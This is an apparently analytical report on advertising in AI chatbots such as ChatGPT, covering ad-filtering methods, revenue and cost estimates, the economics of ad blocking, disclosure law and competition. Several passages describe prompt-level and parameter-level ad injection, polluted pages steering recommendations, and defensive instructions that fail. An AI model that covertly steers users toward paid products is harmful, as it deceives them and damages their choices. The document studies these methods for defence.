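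An operator could also counter users' attempts to avoid steered answers. The test prompts made a polite request, whereas a real operator's prompt could tell the model what to do when a user asks about sponsors, or the operator could build the preference into the model. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025) tested a defensive instruction that tells the model to reject any request to insert product recommendations. It worked when an intermediary had added the advertising to the prompt, but not when the model's parameters had been changed. A user's instruction wouldn't switch off AdSteer's bias either, because the bias acts after the model has read the prompt.

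The most important difference from a real booking site is that the experiment always included the cheaper flight in the text the model received. On a real site, the operator's own search system chooses which flights the model receives, and it could leave out the cheaper one. The model would then produce a neutral, accurate table without it.

### Cleaning an answer on the user's device

A local filter can delete suspicious passages, rewrite the answer, add an instruction to the question, or compare the answer with one from another model. The first two work on the text that arrives, so how the operator added the advertising doesn't matter, as long as it is visible in the wording.

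**Deleting a passage** needs the least computing, because a small detector such as MPNet only has to read the answer. Fastino's extension takes roughly this approach. It uses GLiNER, a model that picks out names and other short items in text, which the company retrained to recognise advertising. The extension is only about 9 kilobytes, so the browser must download the model separately. Fastino calls the model small and fast, but its store page has no timings or error rates.

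Deleting an ad does not fully repair an answer when the ad has shaped the text around it. In one PILA example, the question is about liver problems in traditional Chinese medicine and the advertiser is a liver supplement. The rewriter added a section on how Western medicine views the liver and put the ad inside it. A filter that deletes the ad leaves the rest of the section, which is only there to lead up to the product. In the bloating example, deletion removes too much, because the deleted list item may have been a useful suggestion.

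**Rewriting the answer with a clean model**, AdGuard's preferred method, can repair such passages. In AdGuard's design, a program such as a browser extension uses the user's own access key to send the answer to a language model company. The user therefore pays for the extra request, and another company may read the answer. A model on the user's own device avoids both problems but is slower.

PILA gives some reason to think that a small model could remove ads from answers. If a model with 4 billion parameters can work an ad smoothly into an answer, one of the same size can probably take it out, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, such a model needs about 2 gigabytes of memory, and an 8-billion-parameter model about 4, plus some room for the text. A recent laptop can easily spare that much, but on a phone it would be a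 large share of the memory, and other apps might have to close.

AdGuard and Fastino give no timings, but the AdSteer experiments can be used to estimate how long local rewriting would take. For humanities questions, a method that added one ad sentence to a finished answer generated about 400 tokens per question, while methods with a rewriting pass generated about 815. A filter that rewrites every answer in full would therefore have to generate roughly 400 more tokens. That would take 20 seconds on a phone at an assumed 20 tokens a second, or about 7 seconds on a laptop at an assumed 60, and few people would accept either delay on every answer.

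A filter could save most of that time by using the small detector to check every answer and the larger model to rewrite only the flagged passages. If 2% of answers had ads, a detector like MiniLM would flag about 3% of all answers. Rewriting 60 tokens around an ad would take about 3 seconds on the same phone. This largely answers Ad-Shield's objection that a second model would have to process every answer. However, any ads the detector missed would stay in the answer, and Heineking and colleagues found that MiniLM missed more than a third of the subtlest ones.

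Rewriting can also introduce errors. A small model that rewrites a recipe might change 500 grams to 50, and a filter that strips out every brand would spoil an answer to someone who asked which brand to buy. Users would also have to trust the local model, since a downloaded model could have advertising built into its parameters too.

**Adding an instruction to the question** takes about thirty tokens and causes no noticeable delay. An extension could attach the table request to the user's message, but it would first have to recognise shopping questions, because a request to compare prices makes no sense in a question about homework. The instruction has no effect on ads added after the model has answered, as in PILA. The operator receives the message before the model does, so it could delete the instruction once the wording became common, though extension makers could then vary the wording.

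**Comparing the answer with a second model's** is the only one of the four that can reveal steering without promotional language. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities,

influence = *P*(product, with the commercial arrangement) − *P*(product, without it)

A user can estimate how often a chatbot recommends a brand by asking it several times, but only the operator can measure how often it would do so without payment. A local model can stand in for the unpaid chatbot, but models also differ in what they recommend when no one has paid. If the chatbot names the flour brand Bellgrain first in 60% of its answers and the local model does so in 20%, the 40-point gap combines the effect of payment with ordinary differences between the models. If several unrelated models also stay near 20%, payment becomes a more likely explanation, but the chatbot might still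 have information about flour that the others lack.

If the operator also sells the same model without ads, on a paid plan or directly to software developers, that version is a closer substitute. A consumer organisation could put the same thousand questions to both versions and publish the differences. This would fail if the operator also steered the ad-free version, and it suits an occasional audit better than a filter running on every answer.

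The filter in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* closest to this idea prompts the same model for five brands before giving it any web pages, and can then check later recommendations against that list. A local filter could do the same with its own model and warn the user when the chatbot's first choice isn't on the list. New products and small brands would often set off the warning, because a small model would mostly list well-known names.

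The comparison needs a whole second answer, so it takes as much computing as a full rewrite. The wait can be shorter, because the local model can start as soon as the user sends the question and then has to write only a short list of products.

### When the better option is missing

A filter that deletes or rewrites text using only the chatbot's answer can't restore what the answer leaves out, even with a better model. Suppose a chatbot names only Bellgrain flour. It could give the same answer whether the supermarket has its own flour, equally good and half the price, or sells no flour at all. The filter would produce the same result in both cases, so it can't suggest the cheaper flour in the first without inventing it in the second. It can remove all the praise for Bellgrain, but the cook still won't hear about the alternative.

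This kind of bias can occur without a false statement or a persuasive sentence. Wu and colleagues' models came close to it when they recommended a sponsored flight without giving its price. Removing the recommendation would leave the user with no flight, and softening it would not supply the price.

How a user can recover the missing option depends on where it was lost. If the model received information about both products but mentioned only one, a good question can bring out the other, which is why the table request worked so well. If the operator's search system never passed the cheaper product to the model, no wording of the question will reliably produce it, and the user has to find the information outside the service.

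A local model can supply some of the missing information from memory. Its training data may include the fact that several brands make strong flour and that supermarkets sell their own, but it can't include this morning's fare to Mumbai. For prices and availability, the filter would have to search the web or query a shop directly. The search could return polluted pages, and the shop may have sponsors too.

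Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to fill this role, as they did for air travel. They argue that a sponsor can't charge much extra for long if checking the price costs a fraction of a cent. That is plausible for flights, where two seats on the same route are nearly interchangeable and prices are public. It is much less plausible for questions about which flour makes the best crust, or which therapist or software to choose. No public list ranks those by what the user cares about, so an independent check would require a second opinion from someone who knows the field.

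## Revenue calculations and economic models

Ads in ChatGPT already earn enough to interest investors, but probably not enough to cover the cost of answering questions from the free users who see them. How much ad blocking matters depends on both ad income and that cost.

### What ChatGPT's ads earn

OpenAI reports its ad income as an annualised run rate, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to twelve months. Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, a report for the financial data company PitchBook, says the rate passed $100 million within about six weeks of the February launch. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* also dates the $100 million rate to March. The rate had reached $1 billion by 31 August. Digiday put the corresponding monthly revenue at roughly $83 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*.

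In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualized run rate of ChatGPT's ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If the $3 billion is Cyber Monday's revenue multiplied by 365, ChatGPT's ads brought in about $8.2 million that day, compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary autumn day. Few days of the year are as good for advertising, so $2 billion is the safer figure.

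OpenAI's ad revenue for 2026 will total roughly $0.7 to $0.9 billion if the run rate grew smoothly between the reported dates, and it will be less than $2 billion in any case. OpenAI had forecast $2.5 billion, according to Rolfes.

Ads are also a small part of OpenAI's business. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's total run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, so ads made up about 4% of it. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. If every ad had been blocked since February, its cash burn would be about 2% higher.

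The argument over ad blockers is therefore mostly about later years. OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030 and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, is aiming for 2.75 billion weekly users by then. That would be about $36 per user per year, compared with about $2 today at the $2 billion rate and slightly more than a billion weekly users. Rolfes is sceptical of the forecast because Google needed around 17 years to reach $100 billion in ad revenue and Meta around 15.

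The $2 is an average over all users, including people on the expensive plans, minors, and users in countries without ads, so those who can see ads must bring in more than $2 each on average.

### What a free user costs

OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of its free plan. Rolfes estimates it at about $2.9 billion for 910 million non-paying users, or $3.19 each, but doesn't say what period this covers. The number of users is slightly too high, since the same report gives ChatGPT 905 million weekly users, 55 million of whom pay. Beyond10x's *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models*, a newsletter article, gives $4.8 billion a year for 850 million users, or $5.65 each.

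Both estimates probably come from the same calculation. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference (running its models to answer users) in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. Beyond10x attributes 34% of this spending to free users, which comes to $2.9 billion for 2025, the same as the PitchBook figure, and $4.8 billion for 2026. So $3.19 is probably the cost in 2025 and $5.65 the forecast for 2026, and neither can be used to confirm the other.

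In *Artificial Influence*, an analysis for Contrary Research, Burch (2026) estimates that OpenAI lost about $17 per free user by dividing its $13.5 billion loss from the first half of 2025 by 800 million free users. This treats all of OpenAI's losses as the cost of the free plan. But Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, reports that research and development alone cost $19.18 billion in 2025, most of which OpenAI would have spent even with no free users.

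Computing prices allow a rough check. In an example by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, four Nvidia B200 chips, at $4.50 an hour each, run an open model for 300 people at once, which costs 6 cents per person per hour. At that rate, someone who kept the model busy for an hour a week would cost $3.12 a year. The match with $3.19 is partly luck, because ChatGPT runs other models and people use it for different lengths of time, but a few dollars a year seems about right.

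The cost of serving free users could rise or fall. OpenAI made its cheapest model the default for Free and Go users in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Its engineers later more than halved the cost of serving visitors without an account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*. But free users may ask more questions, and OpenAI may want to give them better models, which would raise the cost.

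### A formula for the loss, and three cases

An operator loses a different share of its ad revenue on each surface, meaning the website, the phone app and so on. For each surface *s*, let *w* be the share of ad revenue it would bring in if nobody blocked ads, *b* the blocking rate and *r* the removal rate. The total share lost is

*L* = Σₛ *w*ₛ × *b*ₛ × *r*ₛ

The shares *w* are shares of revenue, which can differ from shares of ads. If people buy more at a computer, the website brings in a larger share of revenue than of ads. The formula also assumes that people with blockers would otherwise bring in as much revenue per person as everyone else.

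OpenAI publishes none of the three inputs for ChatGPT, so the following cases are assumptions.

1. Blocking works only on the website. The website brings in 30% of ad revenue, 30% of its users have a blocker, and each blocker removes 95% of the ads. The loss is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.95, or about 9%.
2. Filters also reach the apps. The same 30% of users block on every surface and their filters remove 90% of the ads. The loss is 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%.
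3. Browsers or phones come with a filter already switched on. 80% of users leave it on, and it removes 90% of the ads. The loss is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

The first case is the closest to the present, since people can block ChatGPT's ads in a browser but hardly in its apps. Assuming that 30% of website users block ads is high for a site that many people open on their phones. The second case needs a technical change, because filters can't currently work inside the apps. The third case depends on a decision by Apple, Google or another company with similar reach.

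### When ads pay for a free user

Let *R* be the yearly ad revenue per user if nobody blocked ads, and *C* the yearly cost of serving a user. Ads cover the cost when

*R* × (1 − *L*) ≥ *C*

or, rearranged, when *R* ≥ *C* / (1 − *L*). The reported revenue already reflects the blocking that people do now. If the first case describes the present, then today's $2 is what remains after a 9% loss, and *R* is about $2.19. The table shows what that would become in the other cases, and how high *R* would have to be for ads to cover each of the two cost estimates.

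| Case | Share of ad revenue lost | Revenue per user now | *R* needed to cover $3.19 | *R* needed to cover $5.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website only | 9% | $2.00 | $3.49 | $6.18 |
| Filters reach the apps | 27% | $1.60 | $4.37 | $7.74 |
| Filter on by default | 72% | $0.61 | $11.39 | $20.18 |

Even with no ad blocking, ads would bring in less than the lower cost estimate of $3.19 per user. OpenAI would have to raise its ad revenue per user by about half to cover that estimate, or more than double it to cover the higher estimate of $5.65. Only then would blocking determine whether ads cover the cost of free users.

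If the 2030 forecast of $36 per user came true, a service would still earn about $10 per user with an ad filter on by default. That is more than a free user costs now, so the service could survive, whereas one that earned $5 per user before filtering could not. By 2030, though, the free plan might run much more expensive models.

The condition slightly understates the revenue an operator needs because it leaves out the cost of selling ads. Rolfes expects the profit margin on ads to be similar to OpenAI's overall gross margin of 33%, or lower. But that figure probably reflects some of the computing cost already in *C*, so subtracting both *C* and the costs implied by the margin would count some computing cost twice.

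Tunguz's calculation shows the same thing in terms of how often ads must appear. At the average price of Google's search ads, $38.40 per thousand views, one ad every 39 minutes pays for an open model. At the $3.12 Google gets for display ads on other sites, it takes one every three minutes. If blocking removed 27% of the ads, the operator would have to show ads at the search price every 28 minutes, or every 11 minutes with a default filter. A user who chats for ten minutes a day might not notice the change from 39 minutes to 28.

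### What the 16 million blocked ads were worth

eyeo's two blockers removed 16 million ads on ChatGPT between late April and 9 July 2026. OpenAI sells its ads by auction, so there is no single price to apply to them. Until May advertisers could only pay per view and had to spend at least $50,000, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI then added payment per click and dropped the minimum.

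For other platforms, Burch lists average ad prices per thousand views of $6.70 for Instagram, $14.29 for Google and $20 for YouTube. Tunguz gives $3.12 and $38.40 for Google's two kinds of ad.

| Price per thousand views | Value of 16 million ads |
|---|---|
| $3.12 (Google display ads) | $50,000 |
| $14.29 (Google average) | $229,000 |
| $38.40 (Google search ads) | $614,000 |
| $60 (hypothetical premium price) | $960,000 |

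A ChatGPT ad is more like a search ad than a banner because it responds to what the person has just asked. The true value was therefore probably in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

This also gives a way to estimate what share of ChatGPT's ads the two blockers removed. If the run rate grew steadily from $100 million in late March to $1 billion at the end of August, OpenAI earned about $59 million from ads during the weeks covered by eyeo's count. At the search price, the blocked ads would have added 1% to that revenue. If growth came late and the rate was still $100 million in July, OpenAI earned about $21 million and the blocked ads would have added 3%.

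The calculation covers only two products, so total blocking was higher. It also assumes that advertisers would have paid for every blocked ad, although OpenAI had unsold space in those months. A loss of a few percent fits the first of the three cases better than the second.

### Why a blocked ad may cost less than it seems

The loss formula values all viewers equally. There are three reasons to think it overstates lost revenue, one of which holds only as long as people choose their own blockers.

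Ad blocking reduces revenue only when advertisers want to reach more people than remain without blockers. Suppose Bellgrain, an invented flour brand, has $10,000 a day to advertise to people who ask about baking, enough to reach 20,000 of them. If 50,000 such people use ChatGPT that day and 5,000 have blockers, OpenAI can show the ads to others and still collect the full $10,000. ChatGPT still had empty ad space when OpenAI signed up Magnite and PubMatic to help fill it, so some of the ads that blockers remove probably cost OpenAI nothing. This protection disappears as the ad business grows and the space fills up.

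OpenAI says that in most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or other outcomes. When advertisers pay by click, an ad shown to someone who never clicks earns nothing, so hiding it loses no revenue.

One argument is that blockers remove the least responsive viewers, because people who install them tend to dislike ads and would have ignored most of them anyway. eyeo argues the opposite, that its users are keen shoppers and therefore worth paying to reach. Both can be true, because an advertiser gains from the sales an ad causes, not from all sales to people who saw it. In a made-up example, 50 of every 1,000 people with blockers buy Bellgrain's flour if they see no ad, and 51 buy it if they see one. Among 1,000 other people, the numbers are 30 and 33. The people with blockers buy more flour, but the ad adds only one sale among them, compared with three among the others.

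The experiments described earlier suggest that ads work roughly a third as well on blocker users. Applying that ratio to the three cases would reduce the loss from 9% to about 4% in the first and from 27% to about 11% in the second. It would hardly change the third, because people whose phones come with the filter switched on never chose to avoid ads and are worth as much to advertisers as anyone else. A default filter is therefore worse for an operator than its higher blocking rate alone suggests.

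Economists also study ad blocking as a game, in which each player chooses a move while expecting the others to respond. *Ad Blocking* by Gritckevich, Katona and Sarvary and *The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers* by Despotakis, Ravi and Srinivasan, both published in *Management Science*, take this approach. The second paper shows that two competing sites can both earn more when they tolerate ad blockers. Without blockers, a site that shows many ads loses the people who hate them to its rival. Once those people have blockers, they no longer care how many ads a site runs, so the site can show more to everyone else.

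Suppose two chatbots each have 100 users who visit once, and competition for the 30 on each who hate ads has pushed both down to one ad per visit. Each chatbot then shows 100 ads. If those 30 install ad blockers and the other 70 will accept two ads per visit, each chatbot shows 140 ads.

Showing more ads also leads more people to install a blocker, which limits the gain. Doubling the number of ads raises revenue only if more than half of the people who saw ads before still see them. If 30% of users block ads at first, the operator comes out ahead as long as the blocking rate stays below 65%. That is a wide margin, but a chatbot operator also has to pay to answer users who block ads, a cost that websites mostly avoid. The operator would make more money by turning those users away, unless some of them would later subscribe.

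### What the operator can do, and what limits it

Moving people to the app is the cheapest response as long as filters can't reach the app, and it turns the second case back into the first. But the operator can't move everyone. People who use a chatbot for work often have it open on a computer all day, and they won't install a desktop app unless it is clearly better than a browser tab.

Refusing to serve people who block ads saves the whole cost of their answers, which at $3.19 per person per year comes to $319 for every 100 people refused. But Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month, or $96 a year, so if four of those 100 would otherwise have subscribed, they would have paid more than that. In early 2026 about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for it. If people with blockers subscribe at anything like that rate, refusing them saves little or nothing. This comparison overstates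 the value of subscriptions because it leaves out the cost of serving subscribers. Beyond10x's figures put the average paying user's inference cost at about $14 a month, more than the price of Go, although Go subscribers get the cheapest model by default and presumably cost much less than the average.

A lower message limit for people who block ads is easier to defend to users, and OpenAI already sets one for those who turn ads off in the settings. If 30 of 100 free users block ads and a lower limit halves the cost of serving them, the operator saves about $48 a year, nearly a quarter of the $200 that all 100 users bring in from ads. The limit must be low enough to save money but not so low that people switch to a rival, and light users will never reach it.

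An operator can also pay to have its ads let through. eyeo's Acceptable Ads programme accepts labelled ads that stay out of the main content, and ChatGPT's sponsored boxes might qualify. About 35% of blocker users have the programme switched on. In the website-only case, blocking costs OpenAI about $187 million a year at the current rate. Recovering 35% of that would bring in $65 million, or $46 million after an assumed 30% fee to eyeo. The programme would not recover revenue from uBlock Origin users, and some Adblock Plus users might leave if it let chatbot ads through.

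Operators can also earn commission on purchases. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would prefer a fee of around 2% on things people buy through ChatGPT to traditional ads, according to Burch. Hiding ads doesn't affect this fee if the purchase happens inside the chat. At that rate, each weekly user would have to buy $100 worth of goods a year through ChatGPT to match today's $2 from ads. The fee also gives the operator a reason to recommend products whose sellers pay it, so the problem of steered answers remains.

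The last option is to put the advertising into the answer itself, where ordinary blockers can't remove it. Burch cites 53% higher conversion rates for sponsored results shown in line with other results than for display ads. If in-text ads had the same advantage, they would earn about 1.5 times as much as display ads with no blocking, 2.1 times as much if blockers removed 27% of display ads, and 5.5 times as much with a default filter. Better blocking of sponsored boxes therefore gives chatbot providers more reason to use in-text ads, the form of advertising that users like least.

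Fear of losing users' trust holds operators back from selling influence over answers. Altman has said that changing answers in exchange for payment would be a "trust-destroying moment". Besides free users, the subscribers and companies who provide nearly all of OpenAI's income would have reason to doubt their answers. With ads at 4% of revenue, an operator would be risking a lot of income for a small gain. The risk could make more sense if ads grew to half of revenue, or for a smaller company with no subscribers to lose. OpenAI said in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could mean anything from sponsored agents to promotion closer to the answer.

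### Disclosure rules

American and European law both make hidden advertising risky. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and in a 2015 policy statement the Commission applied the ban to ads whose format hides that they are ads. Its staff wrote in 2023 that people should know when an AI product is steering them towards something because of a commercial relationship. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including paid promotion in editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. A 2019 amendment added search results that don't disclose that a trader has paid for a higher ranking.

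How these rules apply to chatbots is partly unsettled. If a chatbot lists three flours and puts Bellgrain first because Bellgrain paid, the list closely resembles a paid search ranking, but a court would have to decide whether a written recommendation counts as a search result. Regulators also have to detect the practice before they can punish it, and the text of an answer doesn't show that it was steered.

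Secretly selling influence over a chatbot's answers would leave a paper trail. OpenAI has tens of thousands of advertisers, and to sell influence to even a fraction of them, it would have to describe the product, set prices and report results. Any advertiser or employee could show those documents to a regulator. Secret steering is more plausible for a few large partners, or in favour of the operator's own products, than as a replacement for the ad business.

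Labeling each paid sentence would make in-text ads nearly as easy for filters to block as ads in separate boxes. A vague notice under every answer would avoid this, but it would lead users to suspect that advertisers might have paid to influence any answer.

### Suing the makers of blockers

The German publisher Axel Springer has spent more than a decade trying to stop Adblock Plus in court. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that offering the blocker was not unfair competition. Springer also sued under copyright law, arguing that a web page's code is a computer program and that a blocker unlawfully alters it by changing the page in the browser's memory. The Hamburg courts dismissed this claim, but on 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly overturned the dismissal. It did not rule that ad blocking infringes copyright, but sent the case back for a closer look at what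 the blocker changes and whether copyright protects it.

If courts accepted Springer's theory, it would most threaten element hiding, the method extensions use to remove ChatGPT's ads, because hiding rules change how the browser builds the page. A DNS filter would probably be safe because it leaves the page unchanged, but it doesn't work on ads that come from the chatbot's own servers. It is far from clear that anyone holds copyright in a chatbot's answer, so the theory might not cover a program that rewrites the answer's text.

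A German judgment would have limited effect. Volunteers in many countries write the filter lists and anyone can copy them, so winning against one company wouldn't remove the rules. An operator that wants to stop its own users from blocking ads can change their accounts right away, while Springer's first case took about three years to reach the top court.

### Who could switch filters on for everyone

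Of the three cases, only the 72% case has blocking remove most of the revenue, and few companies could bring it about. Brave already blocks ads by default, but its 100 million monthly users are a small share of people on the web. Google makes Chrome and Android and earns most of its money from advertising. Since 2018 Chrome has filtered ads by default on sites that repeatedly break an industry standard for intrusive ads. This shows that default filtering is technically easy and that Google uses it only against the worst formats. If Google hid a rival chatbot's labelled ads while showing its own in search, competition authorities would scrutinize it. Microsoft has the same conflict of interest because it makes the Edge browser and sells ads in Copilot.

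Apple has the most freedom to introduce a default ad filter, because advertising is a smaller part of its income. It took a comparable step in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Most of the effect came from showing the question to everyone. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, roughly 8% of its revenue. It rebuilt its ad system to depend less on tracking and by 2025 earned about $196 billion from ads. Unlike the tracking change, though, a default filter would leave Meta with no ads to show.

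Apple would have reasons to hesitate. Google pays it billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in Safari, and a filter that hid Google's ads would put those payments at risk. In 2025 the French competition authority also fined Apple €150 million over the way it introduced its rule that apps must ask permission to track users, and filtering ads inside other companies' apps would be a much bigger intrusion.

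Employers and schools can filter whole networks, but a network filter can't separate ChatGPT's ads from its answers. Employers are also more likely to buy an ad-free business plan, which gives the operator subscription income in place of the lost ad revenue.

### Competition from chatbots without ads

People who dislike ads in ChatGPT can avoid them without a blocker by switching to another assistant. Claude has no ads, and the Gemini app had none in May 2026. Qiu and Mei also found no documented paid advertising in Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat that month. Switching takes a minute, works on phones and avoids every type of ad that the new provider doesn't sell.

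In the short run, a user who leaves costs OpenAI less than one who stays and blocks ads. On the lower cost estimate, OpenAI loses about $1.19 a year on a free user who sees ads, $3.19 on one who blocks them all, and nothing on one who has left. But when a user leaves, OpenAI gives up any future subscription and all the ad revenue it expects to earn from that user in 2030.

A good rival without ads has its larger effect on the people who stay, because it limits how many ads the operator can show to everyone, whereas a blocker changes only what its own user sees. If ChatGPT had to halve its ads to keep people from leaving, it would lose about half its ad revenue, more than five times the loss in the website-only case. Despotakis and colleagues model this competition, which blockers weaken only among the people who have them.

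There is little sign so far that ads are driving people away. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in twelve months, according to Rolfes, but most of that year came before the ads. OpenAI says its measures of trust have stayed strong as the ads spread. Advertisers may be harder to keep than users. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, shortly before the $1 billion announcement, agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT's ads did not perform.

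Rivals without ads also have to pay for their free users, using subscriptions, investors' money or, in Google's case, ads elsewhere. Some may start showing ads once ChatGPT has made them normal, which would ease the competitive pressure. Open models are a more lasting limit, since anybody can set up a service with them. By Tunguz's figures, such a service could support itself with one ad every 39 minutes if it got search prices, so an operator that showed many more would leave room for a competitor with fewer ads. That competitor would first have to attract advertisers, and if it were small, it probably wouldn't get those prices.

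People can also avoid ads by running an open model themselves. A laptop with enough memory to remove ads from a chatbot's answers with a 4-billion-parameter model could use the same model to answer simple questions directly, such as how to make pizza dough. This takes about as much computing as rewriting an answer of the same length, and may be easier for the user. Large commercial models are still better for harder questions, but their users have to put up with the ads, block them or pay.
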